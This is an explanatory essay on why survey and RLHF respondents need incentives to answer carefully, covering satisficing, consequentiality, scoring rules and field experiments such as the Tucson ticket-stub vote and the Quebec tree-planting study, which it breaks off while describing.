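# Getting accurate answers to preference surveys: why respondents need a reason to take care

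## What an accurate answer is and what it costs the respondent

A preference survey is a set of questions about what people want, like or would choose. Governments use such surveys to value things that aren't sold, such as a cleaner river, and companies use them to plan products. AI developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on their judgments. In each case the respondent does the work, but most of the benefit usually goes to someone else. Whoever collects the answers can't tell from a tick alone whether the respondent spent two seconds on it or thought for a minute.

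The *respondent* is the person who answers, and a *stated preference* is what the respondent reports in words, ratings or survey choices. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the person bears, such as paying extra rent to live near a station. Many economists trust revealed preferences more because a careless choice of apartment, unlike a careless survey answer, costs the tenant money. The distinction is not sharp, though. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, treat a survey answer as a kind of revealed preference whenever the respondent believes that it may influence an outcome he or she cares about. Economists call this belief consequentiality, and it makes answering a survey an action like voting.

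An AI system's *principal* is the person it acts for and whose preferences it ought to follow. Sometimes the principal is also the respondent, as when an assistant asks its user which meetings to decline. In RLHF the two are often different people, because developers pay *annotators* to rate or compare outputs that others will use.

An answer is accurate when it matches the preference that the respondent holds. Getting there takes more work than it seems to.

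### From question to answer in four steps

Suppose a town council can afford one change to a bus line. It asks residents whether they would rather have a bus every ten minutes until 10 p.m. or a bus every twenty minutes until 1 a.m. There are four possible answers: a strong or a slight preference for the frequent bus, and a strong or a slight preference for the late one. One of the residents is a nurse who works some evening shifts. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided the answering of an attitude question into four steps, and for the nurse they go roughly like this:

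1. She works out what the question means. Does "every ten minutes" include Sundays? Will the fare stay the same?
2. She searches her memory for anything that bears on it. She recalls some cold waits last winter and two taxis home after late shifts. There may have been six taxis.
3. She forms a judgment, weighing many short waits against a few expensive nights.
4. She picks a response. She leans toward the late bus, and now has to decide whether her leaning is "slight" or "strong."

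Even reading the question takes several steps. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes how people take in the words, group them into concepts, work out how the concepts relate, and then discard the wording and keep only their interpretation. If the nurse misread the question at the start, she may carefully answer the wrong question.

Whoever wrote the question is partly to blame for a misreading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators who rate how "helpful" an AI output is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Even if all three are careful, honest and consistent, their ratings measure different things. The developer has to write a clearer question, because motivating the annotators won't fix this.

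The four steps describe the work of answering but don't explain why anyone would do it. Thirty years later, Tourangeau (2018) similarly concluded in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that the cognitive approach had neglected motivational and social sources of error. A respondent can do each step a little less carefully, or go straight from reading the question to ticking a box. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one.

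### Three ways an answer can fail

The nurse might be tired and tick the first option. In that case she has a preference but hasn't taken the trouble to work out what it is. The council can help by making the question easier or giving her a reason to think about it.

Or she might know that she only slightly prefers the late bus, but tick "strongly" because she expects strong answers to count for more. Asking her to think harder won't help, because she already knows her preference. The council has to change what she gains from the false answer, for instance by offering only two options and counting every reply equally. If she were answering falsely out of embarrassment instead, an anonymous form might be enough.

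Her neighbor drives everywhere and has no view about buses, but ticks a box to be polite. Survey researchers call his answer a non-attitude. More effort or honesty would not turn it into a preference, so it is sensible to let him say that he has no view and to give his tick little or no weight. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend excluding annotators' non-attitudes or giving them less weight. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a person forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Such an answer carries some information, and they recommend handling it with better question design and cautious interpretation. They admit that the two cases overlap.

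Mixing up the failures leads people to apply the wrong remedy. For example, more people tell interviewers that they voted in the last election than in fact voted. Krosnick's review found that part of the gap came from faulty records and from non-voters who refused to be interviewed, but that some people did claim a vote they never cast. Lying seemed the natural explanation, since voting is admirable, but when researchers tried to make it more comfortable to admit not voting, false claims did not fall. Belli and colleagues then warned respondents that memory can confuse one election with another and asked them to think carefully. False claims fell significantly, and the warning helped more as more time passed after the election. So a good part of the apparent lying was probably poor recall, which respondents could reduce by taking more care.

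People do sometimes answer untruthfully. The Becker Friedman Institute's *What Leads to Measurement Errors?* summarizes research that compared survey reports of taking part in public programs with administrative records. Households were more likely to leave out benefits when they had to remember further back, which again looks like forgetting. But stigma also reduced reporting, and respondents sometimes gave a wrong answer when they probably knew the right one.

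Both examples concern facts that somebody could look up. The council has no record to check the nurse's view of the bus timetable against, and it cannot tell from her one tick whether she was careless, strategic or indifferent.

### When care is worth the trouble

Carelessness is the easiest of these failures to put into a formula. Let *c* be what the effort of a careful answer costs the respondent, *p* the chance that her answer decides the matter, and *V* what it is worth to her to have the matter decided her way. If influence is all she cares about, she takes care only when

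*p* × *V* > *c*

Some invented figures illustrate how far the cost of a careful answer can exceed its benefit to the respondent. If the nurse values her time at $12 an hour, forty seconds of thought costs her about 13 cents. If the right timetable is worth $500 to her over the years, and her answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding it, the expected benefit is half a cent.

Half a cent is an overestimate, because it assumes that a hasty answer would certainly be wrong and a careful one certainly right. If a hasty answer is right half the time, the benefit of thinking is only a quarter of a cent. Even under the first assumption, 40 seconds of thought would be worthwhile only if her chance of deciding the matter were better than about 1 in 3,750. Her chance might be that high in a small town council's survey on a close question, but almost never in a national survey. Thirty questions at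 40 seconds each would take 20 minutes, or $4 of her time.

A participation fee doesn't change this comparison. If the council pays every respondent $5, the nurse gets it whether or not she thinks before answering. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) states that, for paid online workers, the difference in reward between an accurate and an inaccurate answer has to outweigh the effort.

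More people answer large surveys with care than the formula implies, so it must leave out some of the benefits of doing so. Krosnick lists motives other than deciding the outcome, including self-expression, intellectual challenge, altruism and the satisfaction of doing a task well. If avoiding a sloppy answer is worth 13 cents to the nurse, she will think. *Do people have differing motivations for participating in a stated-preference study?* gives a rough idea of how common such motives are. Its participants said what they would look for in a hospital's survey of patient preferences. About three quarters cared most about the quality of the study, and about one quarter about convenience and reimbursement. The first group spent longer on the questionnaire, on average. These answers are also stated preferences, and they come from people who had already agreed to take part, so the proportion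 who care most about quality could well be lower in the general public.

Care also comes in degrees, and Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, worked out a version of the effort model that allows for this. Their respondent is honest and wants to report her true position, θ, but sees it only through a noisy impression, *x*. The precision of the impression is τ. If people's average position is θ̄, her best honest report is

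*r* = (θ̄ + τ*x*) / (1 + τ)

The less a respondent knows about herself, the more she falls back on what people in general would say. If the average position on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5, a nurse whose true position is 9 will report 8.2 on average when τ is 4 and 5.8 when τ is 0.25, even though she answers honestly in both cases.

A more precise answer takes the respondent more effort. Her expected squared error is σ²/(1 + τ), where τ is the precision she chooses and σ² measures how much people differ. She weighs this error, multiplied by her motivation to be accurate, *m*, against the effort of introspection, which is lower for people of greater ability, *a*. If each unit of precision takes the same effort, *k*/*a*, her best choice is τ = √(*amσ*²/*k*) − 1, or zero when *amσ*² is no larger than *k*. When τ is zero, she does not introspect and reports the average. Above that threshold, more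 motivation makes her answer more informative. Falk and colleagues leave open where the motivation comes from, so it can be money, social approval or a wish to be truthful.

They also tested the pull toward the average in an experiment with known right answers. Participants looked at 60 images and earned money for accurately reporting how many dots each one contained. Some saw each image clearly for 7.5 seconds, others faintly for half a second. People overestimated the small numbers and underestimated the large ones, and this pattern was stronger among those who saw the images briefly. Because the experimenters set the viewing time, this is evidence of how imprecision affects honest answers, but not that motivation corrects it.

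If respondents guess the average correctly, low effort leaves the survey's overall average about right but makes people look more alike than they are. The town would underestimate how much a minority of night workers want the late bus.

### Being truthful and taking care

An incentive to be truthful makes the true answer the best one to give. But respondents also have to work out what the true answer is, and they need an incentive to do that carefully. Survey designers can easily provide the first incentive and assume it also provides the second.

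Suppose the council drops "slightly" and "strongly" and holds a binding majority vote between the two timetables. A vote for the late bus can only help the late bus, so a nurse who prefers it does best by voting for it. Economists call a question or payment rule *incentive compatible* when no false answer serves the respondent better than the true one, and this vote qualifies. But the nurse's expected benefit from thinking about her answer is still half a cent. Her influence on the result gives her a reason to report her preference truthfully, but not to spend 40 seconds working out what it is.

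The same gap appears when forecasters are paid. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) points out that any such rule will get a truthful forecast once the forecaster has formed one. But not every such rule pays enough to make it worth gathering information to improve the forecast. Suppose a rule pays $1 minus the squared error of a forecast about whether tomorrow's bus will be late. A forecaster who knows nothing says 50% and expects 75 cents. Forty seconds with the bus company's records would move her forecast to either 60% or 40% and raise her expected payment to 76 cents. Lying would always lower her expected earnings under this rule, but the research would add only one cent to them and take 13 cents' worth of her time.

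Multiplying every payment by 14 would solve the problem, but budgets are limited. Chen and Yu therefore cap the payments and search among the truthful rules for the one that makes information most valuable to the respondent. *Optimization of Scoring Rules (2020)* likewise requires the rule to be truthful and maximizes effort within that constraint.

How much effort an accurate answer takes depends on what the respondent already knows. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) contrasts a customer who has bought a product with a worker who checks images for objectionable content. The customer formed an opinion by using the product, so he needs only a reason to report it truthfully. The worker has no opinion until she looks, and she can mark every image as clean without looking at any, so she also needs a reason to look. An annotator who compares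 two long AI answers on an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the image checker, while a user who rates the answer to his own question is more like the customer.

Saying that respondents had no reason to lie does little to defend a survey, because they may also have had no reason to take care. If nothing the nurse cares about depends on her answer, then, as Carson and Groves argue, any response is as good for her as any other. She gains nothing by lying, telling the truth, or thinking about the question. An accurate answer then depends entirely on her conscience or her interest in the subject, which may be enough for three short questions but is less likely to be enough for sixty.

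Respondents can also take care and still answer untruthfully. Among the strategies open to a worker, Radanovic and colleagues include putting full effort into finding the right answer and then reporting a different one. Carson and Groves describe a common way for this to happen in surveys. When people are asked whether they would donate to a new park, a yes makes the project more likely to go ahead but doesn't oblige them to give anything later. Anyone who wants the park therefore has a reason to say yes, and surveys do find far more willingness to donate than people later show. Raising the stakes on such a question would make respondents think harder, but some of that thought would go into working out which false answer would serve them best.

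## Getting respondents to put in the effort

Even if nobody gains by answering the town council's question falsely, the council still has to give the nurse a reason to think for forty seconds before she ticks a box. Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1950s. They have tried leaflets, praise, promises, cash in the mail and payment by results. Most of these improved answers by a few percentage points or not at all.

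### When people take shortcuts

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe many kinds of decisions, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to surveys in *Satisficing*. They thought that a few minutes of questions may satisfy a respondent's wish to express herself or to help, and that people then get tired or bored.

Krosnick later condensed the theory into a ratio, which Medway (2012), in *Beyond Response Rates*, took as the starting point for a study of cash incentives. Leaving out the weight on each term, it is

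likelihood of satisficing = task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

The ratio is most useful as a claim about how difficulty, ability and motivation combine. Nobody can calculate it as a probability, because motivation has no unit and nothing keeps the ratio below one. Because ability and motivation multiply, as they do in Falk and colleagues' model, a clever respondent who doesn't care will take shortcuts, and so will a keen one who finds the question too hard. The ratio also implies that halving the difficulty of a question does as much good as doubling the respondent's motivation, and the council has far more control over its wording than over the nurse.

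Satisficing leaves patterns in the data. A nurse who is doing it might:

- choose the first or last option in a list because of its position
- agree with a statement whatever its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence
- give every item in a grid the same rating, which they call straight-lining
- say "don't know" when she would have given a view if the form hadn't offered that option
- leave out past events that take effort to remember

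According to the theory, these patterns become more common on hard questions, toward the end of an interview, and among people with weaker cognitive skills. None of them proves carelessness by itself. As Krosnick and Alwin point out, someone who agrees with everything may be trying to make a good impression.

They tested part of the theory on the 1980 General Social Survey, a national face-to-face survey of American adults. About 470 people rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts. Parents presumably care more about the subject, but they varied their ratings no more than people without children did. So the test supports what the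 theory says about ability but not what it says about motivation, at least if having children is a fair measure of motivation.

Careless ratings can change what a survey seems to show. When researchers asked parents to rank qualities in children, parents who valued obedience tended to value independence less. In the 1980 ratings this trade-off almost disappeared, with a correlation of −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people who had rated most qualities alike, the correlation reached −0.47. Part of that change is probably built into the method, because dropping people who rated the qualities alike leaves those who favor one side, whether or not the dropped answers were sincere.

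They also describe a starker case from the survey researchers Schuman and Presser. Americans judged whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. Their two answers were strongly related. When interviewers first asked people whether they had an opinion on each issue, and the researchers excluded those who said no, the relation dropped to zero.

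### Polite but unmotivated

Charles Cannell, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, ran one of the longest research programs on respondents' motivation. Cannell and Henson (1974), in *Incentives, Motives, and Response Bias*, summarized its early results, beginning with errors found by checking answers against records. Respondents reported 85% of their doctor visits from the week before the interview, but only 70% of those from the week before that. They reported 95% of hospital stays from the previous month and about 70% of stays from ten to twelve months earlier. They were also more likely to report stays that were long or involved surgery.

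Cannell and Henson avoided calling this forgetting, because respondents could often retrieve the missing events if they had enough reason to search for them. Old or minor events are harder to recall, so recalling them takes more motivation.

They considered three motives that might make a respondent do the searching. She may have a personal goal that the survey serves, for instance if she worries about her savings and the results will inform policies to protect them. She may cooperate out of civic habit, as she does with any request from a university or government office. Or she may want to get along with the interviewer in front of her.

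The first two motives turned out to be weak. Before one health survey, researchers sent people brochures that either linked the interview to good health or presented it as part of being a good citizen. People paid little attention to either version, and reading them made no significant difference to whether people took part or how well they answered. In another study, 94.8% of the people who got an individually typed letter took part, the same as among people who got no letter. Respondents reported their debts more accurately after a letter asking them to help evaluate the interview, but more people also refused to take part, so the improvement probably came just from reluctant people dropping out.

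Cannell and Henson concluded that respondents are "polite, willing to respond, but unmotivated to work."

They had more hope for the third motive. When Cannell's team classified everything that happened in a set of interviews, feedback such as "good" or "you are doing a good job" made up nearly a quarter of what interviewers did. Nobody had trained the interviewers in when to give it, so they may well have praised careless answers along with careful ones. The team then had interviewers use feedback deliberately, and respondents reported more illnesses. In separate experiments, interviewers asked longer questions that didn't request any extra information, and respondents also reported more. Respondents may take a longer question as a sign that the subject deserves effort, or they may just have more time to remember.

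Using feedback and long questions together worked worse than using either one alone, as respondents reported fewer conditions. Education seems to be part of the explanation. Feedback helped only the less educated respondents, while long questions helped only the more educated ones. Cannell and Henson tentatively suggested that educated people may dislike the praise, and that less educated people may find the long questions confusing. If so, each group in the combined experiment got a technique that got in the way as well as one that helped.

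These results may not apply to preferences. Cannell's team could treat a longer list of illnesses as a better one because records had shown that people leave illnesses out. But the council can't assume that the nurse is reporting her preference more accurately if she gives five reasons for wanting the late bus rather than two. Praise may also teach her which reasons the interviewer likes.

### Asking for a promise

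Cannell's group later tried asking respondents for a commitment. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Can you commit to this survey* (2021) quotes a 1981 definition by Cannell, Miller and Oksenberg, in which respondents "make an overt agreement to work hard" at giving complete and accurate information. Once the nurse agrees, she can't rush through the form without breaking her word.

Cannell's group worked face to face, but an online survey can ask for commitment on a single screen, with no interviewer there to encourage respondents. *Respondent commitment* tested this in a German employment survey and compared answers with administrative records. The request had several promising effects, particularly among people who agreed to it. Judging the request by that group probably makes it look more effective than it is, since people who agree to be careful may be more careful to begin with. Comparing everyone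 who saw the request with everyone who didn't is fairer.

Researchers have also tried to replace the interviewer's feedback. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) studied respondents who answered too quickly to have given the question much thought, and immediately told them so. This can slow people down, but a respondent can also comply by waiting a few seconds and then ticking the same box.

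### Cash for taking part

Cannell and Henson expected that paying people to participate would persuade them to give an interview, but would not improve their answers unless researchers clearly linked the money to careful work. They also worried that a paid respondent might try to give the answers the interviewer wanted.

Medway tested a participation payment in a telephone survey of American adults in 2011. About 7,200 people got a letter announcing the call, and a random 40% of the letters included $5 in cash. The money more than doubled the response rate, from 10.9% to 22.8%. Interviewers also needed about 10 calls per completed interview instead of 21, which saved enough to cover the payments and lower the cost of an interview from about $64 to $58.

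Once they were on the phone, the 524 respondents with the $5 behaved much like the 376 without it. Medway compared the two groups on twelve indicators of effort. The paid group skipped slightly fewer questions (2.3% against 2.9%), but they also went through the interview slightly faster, at 16.1 seconds per question against 16.7. The groups hardly differed on the other indicators. The paid group did not give longer answers to open questions, and they were just as likely to agree with statements or to choose an option by its position. Both groups took at least one of several shortcuts, such as giving a round number or skipping the question, on about a third of the items.

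The small difference might be the net result of two larger effects that cancel out. Five dollars may make people feel that they owe the researcher some care, but it also brings in people with no interest in the survey, who would otherwise have refused. Medway's comparison doesn't separate these effects. A survey designer gets both, though, so the net effect is the one to plan for, and it is close to zero. About half of the respondents were 65 or older, so the result might not apply to younger people who answer online surveys for money.

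Larger payments may improve accuracy more. Medway's review includes a 1979 mail survey that asked professors, cabinet ministers and other prominent people in 60 countries factual questions about family planning. Half of those promised $50 for completing it were in the most accurate group, compared with 26% of those promised $25 and 20% of those promised nothing. But the money may also have changed who replied, and respondents could look up the facts.

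When people are paid can matter too. Wolff (2019) found that paying participants as soon as they finished a questionnaire ruined the data, presumably because people hurried so they could leave early. Wolff recommends paying people only after everybody has finished. Paying too little also hurt data quality, and describing the fee as a reward "for the completion of the questionnaire" didn't help.

### Paying for correct answers

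In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to report a better economy than opponents do, even when the question is about a published figure such as the unemployment rate. The two groups may believe different things, or they may know better and give the answer that favors their side. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested these explanations in *You Cannot be Serious* by offering people money for correct answers.

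Researchers ran two national online surveys, in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Each had five factual questions on topics such as the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A time limit made it hard to look up the answers. In 2004, a random group earned $1 per correct answer. In 2008, a third of the respondents earned $2 per correct answer, and another third got no money but saw a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the researchers.

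Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Over the two surveys, bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 with it, so a small incentive to be accurate removed nearly half of the apparent bias. The effect came mainly from people who knew a lot about politics, which makes sense, because payment can't help respondents report an unemployment rate they don't know.

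The free message seemed to work as well as payment. In 2008, bias was 9.9 points among people who got neither incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. However, the margins of error are wide enough that one of the two could easily be much better than the other. The message also hardly changed the share of correct answers, which was 33.2% without it and 33.5% with it. It changed the direction of the mistakes instead, as some people overcorrected and made their own party look worse than it should. That is a real improvement for a survey meant to compare Democrats with Republicans, but less of one for a survey meant to find out what each person knows.

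Prior and colleagues could pay respondents for correct answers because they could check the answers against official statistics. The council can't check preferences about bus timetables this way. If it paid the nurse for the "right" preference, it would first have to decide which preference was right, and she would do best by guessing what it had decided. Even the free message relied partly on having correct answers, because it ended by telling respondents that they would see how many questions they had got right. The council can copy the message's request for care, but it would have to leave out the promise of a score.

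### A surprise bonus and a memory test

Economists have designed payment rules for answers that nobody can check, but respondents often find these rules hard to understand. In *Psychological Mechanisms for Eliciting Preferences and Beliefs*, Friedman, Oh and Webb (2025) tried two simpler methods on 2,428 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

The first method was a gift. Participants signed up for £4 and learned just before the main questions that they would get another £3. People often work harder for an employer who has given them something unexpected, and the researchers hoped that respondents would do the same. A control group heard before agreeing to take part that the pay was £7, so both groups got the same amount, but only the first group got part of it as a surprise.

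In the second method, the researchers told participants that at the end they would pick three questions at random and pay people for giving the same answers again. Honest effort would make this money easier to earn, because people can usually work out a considered answer a second time but have to remember a random one. To discourage cheating, the researchers warned that the wording and order of the options might change, and they disabled text copying. One version offered points with no cash value instead of money.

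For comparison, another group got a conventional incentive. For each of three randomly chosen questions, they received £1 for a correct answer or, if the question was about a preference, the item they had chosen.

Friedman and his coauthors measured quality in two ways. Some questions had right answers, such as short math problems and counting dots. Others came in disguised pairs, which a careful person should answer consistently. For example, one question asked what share of US income will go to the top 20% of earners in 2032, and its partner asked about the bottom 80%. In the control group, 74% of the answers were correct and 61% of the pairs were consistent. In January 2025 they presented these differences from the control group, in percentage points and after adjusting for participants' characteristics:

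| Incentive | Consistent pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise bonus | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Restating answers, for money | +8.4 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Restating answers, for points | +7.0 | −1.9 (not significant) |
| Pay for correct answers | +1.2 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |

The bonus helped modestly on both measures. Participants who got it were also the only ones who reported feeling more thankful for their pay, which supports the idea that they were returning a favor. However, the improvement in correct answers depends on the adjustment. Without it, the improvement was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The bonus also had no clear effect on a further set of questions near the end of the survey, so the gratitude may not last long.

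The memory method did much better on consistency, raising it by 8.4 points, but participants didn't get more of the math problems right, as they should have if they were thinking harder. A respondent who memorizes her answer to the first question of a pair can match it on the second without thinking about either. About one participant in seven admitted to choosing some answers because they were easy to remember, and a few wrote answers down. The consistency gain didn't come from the people who admitted such tricks or said they had memorized their answers, but people can concentrate on remembering without thinking of it as a trick.

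The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 907 people, in which memory couldn't help. They paired different questions whose answers usually go together, such as how serious a threat climate change is and how important it is for a good member of society to help reduce its effects. If the promise of a memory test made people more careful, their answers should have contained less random error, and the paired answers should have correlated more strongly than in the control group, but they didn't.

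This test is imperfect because more care might strengthen some relationships and weaken others. Krosnick and Alwin's work suggests that careless people who give everything the same rating can make two answers look more closely related than they are. But the number of correct answers didn't rise in the second experiment either, and memorizing explains both results. In the working paper that followed, Friedman and colleagues concluded that the memory method does not consistently improve answers, mainly because participants put their effort into memorizing instead of answering carefully.

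Paying for correct answers had surprisingly little effect, given how well it had worked on partisans. The tiny payments may be one reason. Each participant answered at least 14 questions with a right answer and only three questions counted, so a correct answer was worth about 20 pence at most. If thinking harder raised the chance of being correct by ten percentage points, it would earn the participant at most about 2 pence. The kind of question probably matters too. Partisans often knew the answer, or could have made a fairer guess, but had a reason to say something else, whereas someone stuck on a math problem may have no better answer to give.

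All four incentives made people spend longer on the questions and report more effort. A few extra seconds, or a respondent's claim that she tried hard, is therefore weak evidence that her answers improved.

### What a survey designer can use

The council would do best to start with the question itself. Suppose 60% of residents prefer the late bus, but one respondent in five ticks a box without thinking. If the careless ticks divide evenly, 58% of responses will favor the late bus. A surprise bonus that cut the careless share from 20% to 17% would raise that to 58.3%. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the change would be too small to notice.

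Now suppose the careless respondents all tick the first box, which is the frequent bus. The late bus gets 48% and loses. If the council puts the late bus first on half of the forms, chosen at random, its expected share goes back to 58%. This costs almost nothing and improves the result far more than the bonus does. But it doesn't make anyone more careful, and carelessness can still distort comparisons between groups or relationships between answers.

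Because people tire, the survey should be short, with the most important questions early. The council should also avoid wording that invites people to take sides. When Prior and colleagues added President Bush's name to their factual questions, bias seemed to increase and the incentives for accuracy were only about half as effective, although the drop in effectiveness could be due to chance.

A sentence explaining why accurate answers matter and a request to commit to giving them are both worth including. They take respondents a few seconds, so even a small benefit would justify them. The strongest result for such a message comes from partisans answering factual questions, where it reduced bias by roughly two thirds. The nurse has no partisan reason to answer inaccurately, so the council should expect a much smaller effect.

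Prepaid cash gets more people to answer, but the council should expect almost no change in how carefully they do it. If it has already decided to pay $7, it could advertise $4 and add the other $3 as a surprise, which might improve answers by two or three percentage points. However, the lower advertised fee may attract fewer people, and regular respondents will soon expect the bonus. The council should not pay people for repeating their earlier answers, because they would probably just get better at remembering their careless ones.

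## Making respondents believe that their answers count

Bonuses, praise and promises give the nurse a reason to take care that has nothing to do with buses. She may already have a better reason, because she rides the bus and would like the timetable to suit her. Answering the survey is a way to get what she wants, but only if she believes that the council will look at the results before it decides.

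### What has to be true for an answer to count

In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) treat a survey question as consequential only if the respondent cares about the outcome and thinks that the answer might affect it.

Whether a question is consequential for a respondent depends on what she believes. Even if the council intends to follow the survey, the question is inconsequential for the nurse if she doubts that it will. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) gives the example of a voter who is certain that everyone else has already formed a majority. He has no incentive to vote truthfully, even if he is wrong about the others, because he thinks his vote can't matter.

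If either condition fails, economic theory can't predict how people will answer, because its predictions depend on what they stand to gain. They may tell the truth out of habit, tick answers at random, or try to guess the question's real purpose. Carson and Groves note that participants in an experiment without stakes may suspect that naming a high price will get them into a later round with real money.

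Carson and Groves think that few real surveys are like this. They argue that hardly anyone would pay for a survey while planning to ignore it, and that most surveys ask about something respondents care about, if only because their taxes might rise. This is a reasonable argument about the people who commission surveys, but respondents are often less confident that their answers will count.

### Having influence and having to pay

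Suppose the council now asks residents whether it should run buses every ten minutes until 1 a.m. and charge each household $30 a year for them. The better service is worth $20 to the nurse, and she believes that her answer may sway the council. She says no if she expects to have to pay, but yes if she expects the state to cover the cost in the end. Her yes is sensible given what she expects, but the council would wrongly conclude from it that the service is worth at least $30 to her.

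Researchers call the first belief policy consequentiality and the second payment consequentiality. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017), a set of recommendations by twelve specialists, includes both in its definition of consequentiality. A respondent must see some chance that the answers will influence the decision, and must expect to pay if the project goes ahead. Other researchers use the term for the first belief alone. So researchers who report that respondents found a survey consequential may not have asked them whether they expected to pay.

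Whether respondents believe they would have to pay depends largely on how the survey says the money will be collected. Johnston and colleagues recommend a method that is realistic, familiar and binding on everyone. Income tax is a poor choice where many people pay none, and people can reduce what they pay in sales tax by buying less. Some surveys instead describe an unavoidable rise in the cost of living. Voluntary donations are unsuitable because people can say yes and then give nothing. Johnston and colleagues also warn against simply adopting the payment method preferred by the small group that tests the questionnaire, since people may like it because they could get out of paying.

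### How much influence is enough

In theory, even a small chance of affecting the decision gives respondents a reason to answer truthfully. On a yes-or-no question with a binding payment, the truth is the best answer as long as a yes sometimes makes the project more likely to go ahead and never makes it less likely. If the chance that her answer counts falls from 90% to one in a million, a respondent loses less on average by answering falsely, but she still can't gain by it.

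Carson, Groves and colleagues tested this at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona (*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, 2004). About 400 visitors received $10 each for taking part. They voted in groups on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. set a world record for consecutive games played. One of the researchers had collected the stubs at the ballpark, and they were almost impossible to buy elsewhere.

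The proposal passed if more than half of the group voted yes. For some participants, that settled the matter. For others, a ten-sided die then decided whether the vote counted. One group heard that the vote was purely hypothetical. The 2004 draft gives these results:

| Chance that a passing vote counted | Participants | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
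| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

Support was about the same whenever the vote had some chance of counting, and significantly higher when it had none. The hypothetical votes were also harder to predict from participants' age, income and experience as dealers, as one would expect if some people weren't thinking very hard. In *Consequentiality*, a later version of the study, which appeared in a journal in 2014, Carson, Groves and List (2013) also concluded that the results fit the theory.

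The experiment found no sign that weaker influence changes answers, but the groups were small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect. The margin of error on the difference between the 20% and 100% groups is about 17 percentage points, more than the 15 points separating the hypothetical vote from all the others.

Even the lowest positive chance in Tucson, 20%, was high by the standards of a survey. In an evenly divided room of 50 people, one vote is decisive about 11% of the time. If the group's vote then has a 20% chance of counting, each person has about a 2% chance of deciding the outcome, roughly 2,000 times the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the nurse.

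An earlier experiment, by Cummings and Taylor in 1998, seemed to contradict the theory. They had groups in Atlanta vote on paying for booklets warning poor people in New Mexico about an environmental hazard, and support depended on how likely the vote was to count. Carson and colleagues suspected that these voters thought the booklets might get money from somewhere else, perhaps more easily if the vote showed strong support. To test whether this belief could explain the result, they ran two more groups in Tucson, where everyone got a ticket stub if the proposal passed and the die decided only whether they had to pay. The share voting yes was 58.2% when the chance of paying was 80%, and 71.4% when it was 20%.

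These voters had the same reason to say yes as a nurse who expects the state to pay for her buses. A voter with a 20% chance of paying $10 pays $2 on average for the stub, so someone who values it at $5 should vote for it. An analyst who read that yes as a willingness to pay $10 would be wrong, even though the voter answered honestly.

Even a truthful respondent has less reason to think carefully when her answers are less likely to affect the outcome. *Attention, Information Processing and Choice in Incentive-Aligned Choice Experiments* argues this about experiments in which each choice has only some chance of being carried out. That chance stops people from knowingly misstating their preferences, given what they have noticed about the options, but it may not get them to study the options as closely as they would if the purchase were certain.

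Carson and colleagues also checked whether people took less care when their vote was less likely to count. If they had, their votes should have been more erratic at a 20% chance of counting than at 100%, and they weren't. But deciding whether a ticket stub is worth $10 is easy. The researchers caution that the result may not carry over to badly designed surveys that leave people to fill in many details themselves and don't motivate them to make the effort.

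### Planting trees in Quebec

In most surveys, researchers can't roll a die to show people how much their answers count. They tell respondents that officials will see the results and leave them to guess how much influence their answers will have. Vossler and colleagues compared answers to this kind of survey with votes that could cost people money.

Between March and June 2009, 220 volunteers in Quebec City voted on projects to plant trees on farmland, either along a stream or as a windbreak beside a road. The projects were 300, 600 or 1,000 meters long and had one or three rows of trees. Each person voted yes or no on twelve of them, at a personal cost of between C$10 and C$75. The researchers told everyone that policymakers would see the results, and assigned people at random to one of four versions:

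- **Separate lottery (58 people).** A die picked one of the twelve projects. Its chance of going ahead was equal to its share of yes votes, and if it went ahead, everyone paid.
- **Combined lottery (55 people).** Each yes put a chip of the project's own color into a bag, and each no put in a black one. A single draw decided the outcome. Every project had the same chance as in the separate lottery, but it was harder to see that a vote on one project didn't affect the others.
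- **Unknown rule (52 people).** Participants knew that their votes would help determine which project they might have to pay for, but not how.
- **Survey (55 people).** Nobody paid, and no planting could follow directly from the votes.

People in the first three versions received C$100 for coming, and those in the survey received C$50, so that both groups could expect to take home about the same amount. The votes led to three real plantings.

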